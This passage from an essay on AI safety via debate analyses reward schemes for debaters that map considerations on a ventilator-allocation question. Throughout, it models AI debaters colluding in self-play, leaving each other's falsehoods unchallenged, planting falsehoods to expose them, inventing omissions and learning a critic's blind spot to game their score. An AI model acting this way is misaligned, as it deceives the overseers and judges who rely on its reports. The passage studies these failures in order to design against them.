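The table compares this with a debate in which a judge picks the winner. Each debater has already made one false claim and has one turn left, and both move at the same time. *k* is again 0.6. With separate rewards, a successful challenge also cancels the point that the other debater earned for the claim. With a verdict, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. If only one debater exposes the other's false claim, that debater wins. If both or neither do, the judge tosses a coin. The figures are the first debater's average payoff from this turn.

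| First debater | Second debater | Separate rewards, *s* = 1 | Separate rewards, *s* = 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds | Adds | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenges | Adds | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Adds | Challenges | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Challenges | Challenges | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

When *s* is 1, adding is always better than challenging, so both debaters stay silent about the false claims. In the debate for a verdict, challenging is always better. A debater who stays silent while the other challenges raises its own chance of losing from 50% to 80%.

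A trainer could make the separate rewards zero-sum by subtracting the opponent's points from each debater's own. With *s* = 1, a challenge would then be worth 1.2 points, because it earns the challenger 0.6 and takes 0.6 from the opponent, which is more than the 1 point for adding a consideration. But if *k* were 0.4, a challenge would be worth only 0.8, and the debaters would go back to leaving falsehoods unchallenged even though the game is zero-sum. In the verdict game they would still challenge, because adding another consideration doesn't affect who wins. Opposed payoffs therefore encourage challenges only if exposing a falsehood affects the result enough.

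Debaters also give up less by challenging later in a debate. If they earn the weights in our ventilator table, an early challenge could mean giving up the 10 points for years of life gained. Near the end, only a row worth 2 points may be left. Debaters would therefore put off their challenges, and might run out of turns before making them. Separate turns for challenges would solve this, since debaters could challenge without giving up a chance to add something. Any positive *ks* would then be enough of a reward. But debaters would challenge true claims too, so a failed challenge should lose points.

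The same problem appears in Kovařík and Carey's model if we change its scoring. They left lies out of the model because an opponent could point out a lie and the judge could then test and penalise it. This assumes the opponent has a reason to point it out. Their scoring rule gives the opponent one, because each debater loses points for the distance between its own answer and the judge's final belief, and gains points for the opponent's distance.

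If we keep only the penalty for a debater's own distance from the judge's final estimate, two debaters can both get a perfect score without telling the judge anything useful. Suppose the true answer is 1 and the judge's initial estimate is 0.5. If both debaters answer 0.5 and reveal only irrelevant facts, the judge's estimate stays at 0.5 and neither is penalized. Under the full rule, one of them could answer 1, reveal the relevant facts and gain 0.5 from the other's error, provided it had enough turns.

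### Can a model collude with itself?

One model usually plays both debaters, but sharing weights doesn't automatically make them collude, because it doesn't by itself make training maximise their combined reward. If the trainer scores each role separately, an update to one debater's turn depends only on that debater's reward.

In the column with *s* = 2, challenging earns more than staying silent whatever the opponent does. It earns 1.2 rather than 1 if the opponent stays silent, and 0.6 rather than 0.4 if the opponent challenges. Training would therefore make challenges more common in both roles, even though two silent debaters earn 1 each and two challengers earn only 0.6 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it is useful here because it keeps the debaters from protecting each other.

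Adding the two rewards together would remove that protection. The combined reward is 2 if both debaters stay silent, 1.6 if one challenges and 1.2 if both do, so training on the sum would favour silence. A trainer could do this by accident if they gave the whole transcript one score and used it to reinforce both debaters' turns.

Debaters with separate rewards could also collude by responding to each other's earlier behaviour. Suppose that each round brings a new false claim from each side, and that another round follows with probability δ. The debaters spare each other until one of them challenges, after which both challenge in every round. Keeping the truce earns 1 per round, while breaking it earns 1.2 immediately and 0.6 in each later round. The truce holds if

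1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1.2 + 0.6δ/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ 1/3.

If both debaters are told which round is the last, neither gains by keeping the truce in that round. Neither then gains by keeping it in the round before, and so on back to the first. A random ending would stop a debater from saving an attack for a final turn that nobody can answer, but it would also make a truce easier to sustain.

Models might never learn such a truce in training. A model would have to learn to spare only opponents that had spared it, while ordinary updates were training it to challenge. The experiments that trained debaters to win provide little evidence about this, because those debaters would have gained nothing by sparing an opponent.

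### One reward for the whole map

If both debaters receive the same score for the finished map, neither gains by repeating the other's points or claiming credit for them. If the judge scores maps accurately, producing the best possible map is an equilibrium, since neither debater can improve on it, but there can also be worse equilibria.

Suppose a map on ventilators contains a false survival figure. The first debater can delete it, and the second can add the right one. If only the first acts, the map has a gap, and if only the second acts, it has two figures that contradict each other. The table shows the score both debaters receive.

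| | Second debater does nothing | Second debater supplies the right figure |
|---|---|---|
| First debater keeps the false figure | 6 | 4 |
| First debater deletes it | 4 | 10 |

Fixing the map together earns 10, but doing nothing is also an equilibrium, because either debater would lower the score from 6 to 4 by acting alone. Taking turns helps, since the second debater can see the gap and fill it, though it may not do so reliably early in training. If it fills the gap with probability *r*, the first debater gains by deleting the figure only if 10*r* + 4(1 − *r*) > 6, so *r* must be above 1/3.

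A shared reward works much less well if the judge believes the false figure. Suppose a falsehood raises the shared score by *v* if it goes unexposed, and changes it by *c* if one debater plants it and the other exposes it, both relative to a debate without the falsehood. Once the falsehood has been planted, the debaters gain by exposing it only if *c* is greater than *v*. But if *c* is above zero, they also gain by planting falsehoods in order to expose them. Since *v* is positive, any *c* large enough to encourage exposure also encourages planting. Separate rewards avoid this problem because the trainer can penalize the debater who plants the falsehood and reward the one who exposes it.

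Outside checks can make honesty the best strategy under a shared reward. Suppose that *v* is 1, experts check 20% of maps, and both debaters lose 10 points if the experts find an unexposed falsehood. Leaving a falsehood unexposed then earns 0.8 − 2, or −1.2 points on average. If the debaters lose only 0.5 points for exposing it themselves, their best option is to plant nothing, and their second best is to correct what they planted. However, this relies on experts who can find the falsehood without help, and debate was meant to help people who can't.

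### Rival advisers in economics

Economists have long studied whether a decision maker can rely on advisers who have a stake in the decision. Some of their results suggest that advisers with opposed interests are very effective at bringing out the truth, and that their payoffs don't always have to be zero-sum. But in most of these models, advisers can hide facts but can't make them up.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when advisers provide verifiable information, competition between them may be unnecessary if the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the relevant facts and the advisers' preferences. Such a person can treat silence as a bad sign. For instance, if a debater defends an age rule without giving survival figures, a committee that knows the figures exist can assume they are unfavourable, but a committee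 that has never heard of them can't.

Competition between advisers isn't generally enough for a less informed or less sophisticated decision maker. But Milgrom and Roberts found that it can reduce or even remove the need for knowledge and scepticism if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. This is a problem for a map without a winner, because people who need a map often don't know which considerations to ask about, and so would benefit most from opposed debaters.

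Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, describe a more hopeful result from Milgrom and Roberts. If, whatever the truth is, at least one adviser wants it known, full disclosure is the only equilibrium. This condition is weaker than a zero-sum game. A trainer would have to ensure that some debater gains whenever an important fact comes out, but the other wouldn't need to lose by the same amount.

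With zero-sum payoffs, withholding the truth is even harder. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (Ravindran and Cui, 2020) models advisers who each choose an experiment and can't hide or alter its result. Suppose the hospital will adopt an age rule if it is at least 60% confident that the rule saves more years of life, and its initial confidence is 30%. A supporter with no opponent could design a study with an even chance of raising this confidence to 60% or lowering it to zero. The hospital would then adopt the rule half of the time, although the rule is better only 30% of the time. An opponent could commission a study that settles the question, lowering the adoption rate to 30%.

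Either side can force full disclosure in this way, so in every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, each side must get exactly what full disclosure would give it. If the decision maker remains uncertain, one side usually benefits, so the other would prefer to reveal more. Ravindran and Cui prove that the decision maker learns the truth in every equilibrium unless the payoffs have a special linear form. Their proof relies directly on all equilibria of a zero-sum game having the same value.

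They also note that if payoffs are close to such a zero-sum game, every equilibrium still reveals almost everything. In this model, a trainer could add a small reward for coverage to a mostly zero-sum game without losing much disclosure. The result can fail if the advisers can choose from only a very limited set of experiments.

Sornwanee's three-debater game shows how much depends on reliable evidence. It is also close to zero-sum, since the debaters mostly compete for a fixed prize, yet they all give the false answer. They can always find persuasive evidence for any answer, true or false. If they all choose the same answer, there is no debate phase, so nobody presents evidence against it.

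Competition can even suppress reliable information if payoffs aren't opposed. In one of Gentzkow and Kamenica's examples, two companies sell drugs that each have a 20% chance of working well for a given customer. Half the customers always buy the drug that looks better. The rest buy it only if they are more than 50% sure it will work. Each company can let customers find out whether its drug would work for them, which affects sales as follows.

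| What the companies reveal | First company's share of customers | Second company's share of customers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals anything | 25% | 25% |
| Only the first reveals | 20% | 40% |
| Only the second reveals | 40% | 20% |
| Both reveal | 34% | 34% |

Each company sells more by staying silent, whatever the other does, but both would sell more if both revealed the information than if neither did. If each could also reveal how well the other's drug works, full disclosure would be an equilibrium. Debaters should likewise be free to raise any fact about either side's case.

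Gentzkow and Kamenica give a general condition for this. Whatever their preferences, competing advisers never reveal less than colluding ones would if each adviser can reveal alone anything more that the group could reveal together. If the colluding group would reveal more, at least one adviser must prefer that outcome, and that adviser can reveal the rest alone. Two copies of a model have the same information, so they nearly meet this condition. But a word limit can keep them from meeting it, because one debater may not have room for everything that two could say. Kenton and colleagues needed such a limit to stop the critic from overwhelming the judge.

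Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee much disclosure either, because colluding advisers may reveal very little. If neither debater gains when a fact comes out, both can leave it out in equilibrium. Gentzkow and Kamenica also make several assumptions that fit a trained debate poorly:

| Assumption in the model | What can happen in a debate between models |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees the true result of each adviser's experiment | A debater can invent or distort evidence |
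| Revealing information costs nothing | Every point uses up words and turns |
| Advisers choose what to reveal at the same time | Debaters may take turns, so each can stay quiet to avoid provoking the other |
| Nobody can drown out information with useless messages | A debater can bury a good point under padding |
| The decision maker can process everything | A judge may miss a point or favour the longer argument |

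### The cost of finding information

Another reason to hire opposed advisers is that finding a good argument can take work. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) considers an employer who can't see how hard advisers work and pays them only according to the final decision. As Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the result, two advocates with opposed interests are better than one unbiased investigator because they either find more information or cost less. In our example, if the hospital pays only for a change of policy, an investigator who finds equally strong reasons on both sides may earn nothing.

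This result assumes that the employer can't pay for the information itself, whereas a trainer who rewards a map is trying to reward information directly. *Partisan Advocates*, a later paper in the *Bulletin of Economic Research*, allows payment for both the information and the decision, and still finds that partisan agents cost less to hire than impartial ones. That saving may not matter much to a trainer, who doesn't spend money on reward points. But a trainer still has to decide which rewards will make debaters search harder, and giving each debater a side may help even if neither side wins.

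Assigned sides could also encourage debaters to withhold facts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to shift another model's opinion on contested claims. Even Llama 3.2 3B became much more persuasive, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of receiving model. Cheng and You report that revealing some of the information often persuades better than revealing all or none of it. Their persuader had no opponent to supply the missing facts. The experiment therefore shows what an opponent would have to correct, but doesn't test whether one trained alongside the persuader would do so.

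### Competition between AI advisers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) applies the economics of competing persuaders to AI systems and also draws on the literature on AI debate. A trainer relying on competition between advisers has to consider where the advisers' differences come from. Companies and lobbyists already have different interests, but two copies of the same model have the same knowledge and leanings, so only their instructions and rewards set them against each other. If neither copy has any reason to bring up trust in hospitals, adding a third with the same incentives won't help.

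*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) proposes a framework for designing rewards when an AI agent's preferences and capabilities are both unknown. It assumes that an agent can hide a capability but can't fake one. For example, a debater who knows discrimination law could leave it out of a map, but one who doesn't couldn't make a sound legal argument. The reward for a map should therefore give debaters a reason to show what they know.

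Bergemann and colleagues analyse examples that include scoring agents with the help of their peers and linking agents' rewards so that they compete. Linked rewards are promising for maps because they can create opposition without an overall winner. For example, a trainer could reward each debater for adding more of the reference set than its opponent. But subtracting one debater's score from the other's doesn't guarantee that either will challenge false claims, as the case with *k* = 0.4 shows. Scoring by peers has a different weakness in self-play, where two copies of a model rewarded for agreeing can agree because they make the same mistakes. Bergemann and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and their examples as stylised, so the work provides a framework for designing such rewards but not yet evidence that they work in training.

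### Small contests over single claims

A more practical compromise is to keep verdicts for individual factual claims but not for the debate as a whole. Debaters would earn separate rewards for building the map, and could dispute a claim such as "older people avoid hospitals with age rules" in a short contest. The loser would transfer *t* points to the winner, and a loser who had written the claim would also give up the 1 point earned for it.

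Each contest is zero-sum again, like the original game, and still depends on a judge who favours the truth and an opponent who can find the flaw. But the judge's task is easier, because the judge has to assess one claim instead of an entire policy.

Suppose the opponent refutes a false claim with probability *k*, and contests don't use up turns for adding considerations. Challenging the claim earns (2*k* − 1)*t* on average, so the opponent gains whenever *k* is above 1/2. If the opponent always challenges, the author's average reward is

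(1 − *k*)(1 + *t*) − *kt*.

This is negative if *k* is greater than (1 + *t*)/(1 + 2*t*). With a stake of 1 point, the false claim is not worth making if the opponent has more than a two-thirds chance of refuting it. With a stake of 3, the threshold falls to 57%.

However, the payoffs are opposed only after a contest has begun. Both debaters could still gain by leaving each other's false claims unchallenged, since each would keep the point for its own. A trainer can prevent this by choosing claims at random and requiring the other debater to challenge them. The next table shows the average reward for the debater who made the claim if the trainer selects a quarter of the factual claims and sets a stake of 6 points.

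| Claim | Chance of surviving a contest | Average reward for making it |
|---|---|---|
| False survival figure | 20% | −0.1 |
| True but hard to prove, such as the loss of trust in hospitals | 40% | 0.55 |
| True and easy to support | 90% | 2.18 |

This arrangement discourages false claims without excluding those that are hard to prove. But it also forces debaters to attack some true claims, and a few of those attacks will succeed. When a claim loses a contest, the map should therefore keep it and record that it lost and why, so that the committee can look into it.

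Debaters might also disguise factual claims as value judgments to keep them out of contests. A debater could replace "older people will avoid this hospital" with "this rule betrays the trust of older people". The second version still suggests that trust will fall, but a judge can't easily test it. To limit this, a trainer could ask another model to list the factual assumptions behind each argument and include those in the random selection.

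A trainer shouldn't hold contests over whether equal worth matters more than years of life, since that would again train debaters on one judge's values. The stakes and survival rates here are illustrative, because nobody appears to have trained debaters with this combination of rewards.

### Honesty, completeness and fair weighting

Holland and colleagues point out that honest debaters can still choose which truths to tell, so a trainer who wants a good map has to encourage accurate claims, a complete set of considerations and a fair sense of their importance. Removing the overall verdict affects these three goals differently.

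The argument for accuracy holds up best without a zero-sum game. A map can be accurate even if the debaters' payoffs aren't opposed throughout the debate, as long as someone gains by refuting each false claim and the judge can recognise a good refutation. Local contests can meet these conditions for many factual claims, but not for claims whose flaws neither debater can find.

Rewarding debaters on the overall verdict didn't guarantee completeness in the first place. Even in Ravindran and Cui's model, if the decision maker has only a few options, the advisers typically reveal enough for the best choice, but not necessarily everything. A coverage reward is better here because a debater can earn it for any consideration on the list, including one that favours neither side, such as the burden on staff.

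An opposed debate gives readers one way to judge how much might be missing. When debaters present their strongest arguments first, as in Kovařík and Carey's model, each side's remaining arguments are no stronger than its most recent one. After three rounds of our ventilator example, the two sides' latest arguments were worth 2 and 4 points, and two considerations remained. Each could be worth at most 4 points, so together they could shift the balance by at most 8, and they actually shifted it by 3.

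Giving credit to whoever names a consideration first would preserve the ordering from heaviest to lightest, because each debater would gain by naming the heaviest ones before its opponent. A shared reward wouldn't, since the order makes no difference to the final map. In either case, the calculation works only if the reader knows how many considerations are left. Neither a verdict nor a coverage reward gives debaters a reliable reason to reveal a consideration that is on nobody's list, so a critic rewarded for finding omissions would have to find it.

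Fair weighting has the weakest support. The economic models assume a decision maker who already knows how to weigh each piece of evidence, but the hospital committee's members disagree about the weights. In a debate for a verdict, each side exaggerates the importance of its own arguments, and the two exaggerations needn't cancel out. Dropping the verdict removes this reason to exaggerate, but it doesn't reward balance. A debater could describe dependants in six vivid sentences and equal worth in one dull one, and still get full credit for covering both. Letting committee members apply their own weights would help, as long as the map described each consideration clearly enough.

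## Can a critic paid to find omissions restore the pressure?

An omission critic is a model rewarded for naming an important consideration that a map leaves out. It gives the debaters an opponent again, but its reward doesn't depend on which answer the map favours. Nobody appears to have trained debaters against such a critic, so the case for it relies on a simple game and experiments with related tasks.

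### The worst omission

Suppose a map has room for only five considerations. The game then goes like this:

1. The two debaters take turns adding or replacing considerations until the map is full.
2. The critic reads the map and names one consideration that it lacks.
3. The judge decides whether that consideration is really absent and, if so, how much it matters.
4. The critic gains that many points, and the debaters, who share one score, lose them.

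This makes the game zero-sum, like the one Irving and colleagues proposed, but neither player is rewarded for supporting a particular answer to the ventilator question. The critic gets the same reward for finding a missing reason to favour the young as for finding an equally strong reason not to.

The table shows four maps of five considerations, using the weights from our ventilator table.

| Map | Weighted coverage | Worst omission |
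|---|---|---|
| The five heaviest considerations | 33/40 | Trust in hospitals, 3 |
| Trust in hospitals replaces discrimination law | 32/40 | Discrimination law, 4 |
| Trust in hospitals replaces equal worth | 28/40 | Equal worth, 8 |
| Burden on staff replaces years of life gained | 25/40 | Years of life gained, 10 |

Debaters who expect the critic to find the heaviest omission should choose the map that makes it as light as possible. If *w*(*x*) is the weight of consideration *x*, the debaters' loss under best play is

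min over maps *M* of five considerations (max over *x* not in *M* of *w*(*x*)).

Here that is 3, because six considerations in the table weigh 3 or more and a map with five places must leave out at least one of them. The first map leaves out only the lightest of the six, which weighs 3. Every other map of five leaves out something that weighs at least 4.

We needed the whole table to work this out, but the judge only has to weigh the one consideration the critic names, so the trainer doesn't need a complete reference set. Suppose the critic names treatment time, which isn't in our table, and the judge gives it 7 points. The debaters lose 7 points, and in later debates they score higher if they put treatment time on the map instead of discrimination law.

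When every consideration takes up the same amount of space, the same map scores best under a coverage reward and in the omission game. The best map can differ when some considerations need more space. Suppose a map has 60 words left. Equal worth needs all 60, while discrimination law, trust in hospitals, dependants and burden on staff need 15 each. Those four have a combined weight of 11, so including them earns the higher coverage reward. In the omission game, the penalty is 8 for leaving out equal worth but only 4 for leaving out all four of the others. I expect most committees would prefer the map that includes equal worth, since one missing major reason can mislead them more than several missing minor ones.

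Only the worst omission counts, which weakens the game as a training signal. If every map in a group of training samples omits years of life, they all score −10, and the debaters learn nothing from the other differences between them. A trainer could let the critic name three omissions and penalize the debaters for all of them. If the critic could name every omission, the game would amount to a coverage reward again, with the critic writing the list.

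### An adversary that changes the judge's mind

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a related game. One model predicts what a person will think about a question once the procedure ends. An adversary then writes an argument to move the person as far as possible from that prediction. The first model predicts again, and the two repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing. The trainer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, which should by then report what the person would think after hearing all the relevant arguments.

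The name comes from prediction markets. Suppose the predictor gives a 40% chance that the hospital committee will approve the age rule. A share that pays $1 if the committee approves then costs 40 cents. A trader who knows an argument that would raise the chance to 70% can spend a dollar on these shares, present the argument and expect $1.75 back. If the argument would instead lower the chance to 10%, a dollar spent on shares in rejection, at 60 cents each, returns $1.50 on average. Traders can therefore profit by pointing out an important omission, and the price settles only when nobody has an argument left that would move it.

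Hubinger argues that market making should cover more ground than a debate, which shows the judge only the best case for the two most convincing positions. But the adversary earns its reward by changing the person's view, so it might earn nothing for mentioning the burden on staff, which counts both ways but still belongs on the map of arguments. The predictor can also learn to allow for an argument that nobody states. The forecast would then be good, but the committee would never see the argument. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) extends the idea to several language models that trade while presenting evidence, and the result is still a probability.

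The adversary also has to be myopic, meaning it cares only about its reward for the current step. Hubinger worries that an adversary that planned ahead would release its information in small pieces to earn more over time. An omission critic with one turn per map can't do this, but one that may name three omissions can do something similar by splitting equal worth into dignity, equal rights and respect for the old.

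A persuasive falsehood would also change the person's view, and Hubinger accepts that the process could settle on a view based on false arguments. His remedy is cross-examination, as in Barnes and colleagues' debates, except that the adversary questions an earlier copy of itself and earns a reward if exposing a lie moves the person's view back. The omission critic needs a similar check, because a judge might give heavy weight to a consideration the critic made up.

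A comment on Hubinger's post also points out that a debate judge only has to decide which of two arguments is better, while the person in market making has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. If each argument can add only two numbers, a debate about the sum of a thousand numbers takes about ten steps, but market making needs on the order of a thousand arguments. The omission critic has only one short turn, so it will do best with omissions whose importance is obvious once it mentions them. Treatment time is probably one of these, but a subtle effect of the rule on next year's hospital admissions might not be.

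### Earlier critics

OpenAI was training models to criticise other models' work well before the recent debate experiments. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to imitate human critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The experiments also suggested that large models may be able to recognise flaws that they don't mention in their critiques. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train a model to critique computer code. On naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, though less often when it worked with a person.

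A newer method pays critics for what other models got wrong. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, trained three generators to solve mathematics problems and then three critics to improve on their answers. Apart from a small term for length, a critic's training signal is

2 × (1 if the critic is right, 0 if not, minus the generators' average accuracy on that problem).

A right answer is worth 2 if all three generators failed, 1.33 if one succeeded, and nothing if all three succeeded. The full system raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 39.9% to 41.9%. Pulici and colleagues also found that their critics improved on the generators' answers more often than any other model they tested.

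The gain is small, and two models trained by other methods on much more data did better. The generators had also finished training before the critics started, so they lost nothing when a critic beat them. In the omission game, the debaters would have to learn from the critic's success. Also, nobody can check a map for missing important moral considerations the way a trainer can check a mathematics answer.

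### Can models see what is missing?

Unlike a bug in code, an omission leaves nothing for a critic to point at. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models notice missing text under easy conditions. Its 4,302 tasks use poems, number sequences and code changes with about 10% of the lines deleted. Each model saw the original and the shortened version and was asked which lines were gone.

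The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of missing lines a model finds with the share of its answers that are right. The last two rows come from a later run in *Croissant Tasks* (Benjelloun, Bianco and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Poems | Number sequences | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 |
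| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, original prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 44.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, more general prompts | 98.6 | 100 | 23.4 |

Gemini averaged 71.2, the highest of the 14 models in the original study. Three of the models also did the reverse task, finding added lines, and scored close to 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code changes. That comparison is a little unfair because the added lines came from *Harry Potter* and must have stood out.

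Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a model relate each piece of text to others. A gap contains no text to attend to. When they marked each gap with a placeholder, scores rose by 35.7% on average, which fits this explanation. A critic can't use that fix, because placing the marks requires already knowing what is missing.

Newer models do better, at least on the easier tasks. Benjelloun and colleagues used AbsenceBench as one example while testing a format for describing experiments. Their first full run went much worse than the table shows, and they got these scores only after splitting the work into batches and rerunning the batches that failed their checks. The benchmark's own website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still ranked only the original 14 models in June 2026, so it is a poor guide to current models. Claude 4 Sonnet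 isn't a recent model either.

The remaining weakness is false positives. On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet found 99.9% of the missing lines with the original prompts and 92.6% with the general ones, but it named 13 or 26 lines per task, depending on the prompts, when only about 4 were missing. An omission critic that did the same would find the real gaps but list them among a larger number of invented ones.

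### An argument that nobody has made

Someone reviewing a map of the ventilator question has no original to compare it with. Clinical notes are somewhat closer to this problem, because a doctor's note should record the important facts from a consultation but isn't a transcript of it.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs, each with a complete note and a flawed version. They tested eight designs for a judge that reads the conversation and scores the note. When the flaw was something added or altered, the judges ranked the complete note higher in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the flaw was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63%, where 50% is chance. Rewording the prompt, taking several votes and letting a program optimise the prompt changed how often the judges flagged problems but did not make the flags much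 more reliable.

The model did better when it first listed the facts in the conversation, then checked whether each one was in the note. One version of this method flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete notes. Another, which did everything in a single call, flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both still missed most omissions, and they did badly when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

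An omission critic could work the same way. Before seeing the map, it would write its own list of considerations about ventilators, then check whether the map contains each one. Checking for a specific item, such as discrimination law, is much easier than working out what is missing.

The critic still has to think of discrimination law. It might catch such omissions even if it were a copy of the debaters, since Zhu and Lazar found that when models are asked for a rubric, they list many moral considerations that they leave out of ordinary answers.

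*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons for both hope and doubt. In one test, a model saw 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter", and either listed every word that fitted or judged the words one at a time. The largest Qwen2.5 model had an F1 score of 0.48 for listing and 0.77 for judging. This suits the omission game, where the judge only has to consider one named candidate. The critic's job is harder because, as Chen and colleagues point out, finding a missing item means doing the author's work again. When models reviewed answer lists containing planted errors, they caught wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

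Most of these tests gave the models no time to reason. When GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap between judging and listing almost disappeared on tasks where a short rule defined the right answers. No short rule defines the considerations that bear on a moral question. Writing tests for computer programs also lacks such a rule, and on that task reasoning narrowed the gap for a Claude Opus model but didn't help GPT-5.1.

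### When the critic has a blind spot

If neither the critic nor the debaters identify treatment time as a consideration, the debaters lose no reward for leaving it out. This is a weakness of using one model for every role, and more training against the same critic won't fix it.

A blind spot that only the critic has can do more harm than that. Suppose the debaters can identify discrimination law as an important consideration but have learned that the critic never mentions it. If they include the five heaviest considerations, the critic names trust in hospitals as an omission and they lose 3 points. If they replace discrimination law with trust, they lose only 2, because that is the weight of the heaviest omission the critic can name. Training would then teach them to leave discrimination law off the map.

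A trainer could rotate critics from different model families so that debaters can't learn the habits of any one critic, though the critics may still miss the same things. It may help more to give the critic material that the debaters haven't seen, such as court rulings, patients' complaints or interviews with intensive-care nurses. People could also play the critic in a random sample of debates. The debaters would lose 7 points if a nurse mentioned treatment time once, and if they couldn't predict which debates a nurse would review, they would have a reason to include treatment time in every debate.

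### How much does an omission matter?

The judge no longer chooses an answer, but it decides how much weight each consideration gets, so its values still affect the training. If it gives no weight to people having a fair share of life, the debaters can leave that consideration out without losing any reward.

One way to reduce this problem is to penalize the debaters by the highest weight that any committee member gives to the missing consideration. If one member thinks a fair share of life deserves 6 points, leaving it out could lose the debaters 6 points, however little the other members care about it. The debaters would then choose the map that keeps the strongest complaint as weak as possible. A member could abuse this rule by giving everything a 10, so each member should have a fixed number of points to share out.

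Models may also be inconsistent judges of importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how serious clinical details were, their agreement was barely better than chance (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, two other models reached 0.66. The two figures come from different models and somewhat different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference. Still, a judge in the omission game should have guidance on what makes a consideration important, written by people with different views.

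### Trivial and invented omissions

Trivial omissions are not much of a threat if the judge weighs them properly. A critic that complains about hospital parking when equal worth is missing scores nearly 8 points less than it could. It would do better to present a point already on the map as new, which is the critic's form of padding. The judge should therefore reward a consideration only for what it would add to the current map.

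Invented omissions are more dangerous, and the critic has more to gain from them as the debaters improve. Suppose the critic could falsely claim that a national guideline tells hospitals to put the young first. The judge would have a 40% chance of believing this and awarding 10 points, so the lie would earn 4 points on average. If the map leaves out equal worth, the critic does better by pointing that out, because a 90% chance of 8 points averages 7.2. The best map's heaviest real omission is trust in hospitals. The next table shows the critic's average reward against that map if each claim the judge rejects transfers a fine from the critic to the debaters.

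| Fine | Trust in hospitals (3 points, 90% chance) | Invented guideline (10 points, 40% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |

Any fine above 2.6 makes it better for the critic to report a real omission than to invent one. The debaters should also have a chance to reply before the judge decides. The zero-sum game is useful here too, because debaters who expose an invented omission avoid the loss and collect the fine. But they also gain by denying a real omission, for instance by claiming that the entry on prognosis already covers equal worth. The judge then has to recognize that the claim is false, just as in an ordinary debate.

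### When to stop

A critic can nearly always find one more consideration. To keep it from objecting forever, the trainer could require it to name the entry on the map that the new consideration should replace. The critic would earn the difference between the two weights and could pass if it had no replacement to propose.

If the map had trust in hospitals in place of equal worth, the critic would propose swapping them back and earn 8 − 3 = 5 points. If the map already had the five heaviest considerations, the critic's best swap would replace discrimination law with trust and lose it a point, so it would pass. When no swap would improve the map, no consideration left off it outweighs any on it, so the debaters have already found the five heaviest. The judge only has to compare two considerations at a time to decide whether to stop.

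A critic may also pass because it can't think of anything. Running it several times helps less if it misses some omissions every time. Suppose there's an even chance that a map has a serious omission, and that each run of the critic would find it 30% of the time. If the runs were independent, eight passes in a row would reduce the chance of a serious omission from 50% to about 5%. But if the critic could never find one in five serious omissions, and found the others at the same 30% rate, eight passes would leave a 20% chance, and even a thousand would leave about 17%. After a few passes, the trainer should switch to another critic or ask a person.

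### A second power for false claims

Looking for omissions doesn't check whether the claims on the map are true. Suppose the entry on years of life includes a false survival figure. The omission critic earns 3 points for pointing out that trust in hospitals is missing, but nothing for pointing out the error. It might submit the correct figure as a missing consideration, but a judge that followed the rules would reject it because survival is already on the map.

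The trainer could therefore also let the critic challenge a factual claim on the map, in a short contest like those for single claims. These challenges need a separate turn, as the debaters' do. Otherwise the critic might go after the 10 points for years of life and never mention trust in hospitals. Using a separate model for each job might be better, because the judges that Fox and colleagues tested were much better at finding altered facts than missing ones.

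The two powers also correct each other. Debaters who face only challenges tend to leave out claims that are hard to prove, and an omission critic makes them pay for that. Suppose the map has room for six considerations, and trust in hospitals has a 40% chance of surviving a challenge. If the debaters include it, their worst omission weighs 2, and they have a 60% chance of losing the penalty *t*. If they replace it with dependants, which we can assume is safe, their worst omission weighs 3. They should include trust if

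2 + 0.6*t* < 3, or equivalently *t* < 1.67.

If the penalty for a lost challenge is 1 point, the debaters lose 2.6 points on average by including trust and 3 by leaving it out. With a penalty of 3, they would leave it out. So a trainer who wants debaters to include contested considerations has to keep the penalty fairly small, but a small penalty also deters lying less. And if the debaters and the critic all believe the same wrong survival figure, the critic won't challenge it, whatever the penalty is.

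## How could one test whether such a reward works?

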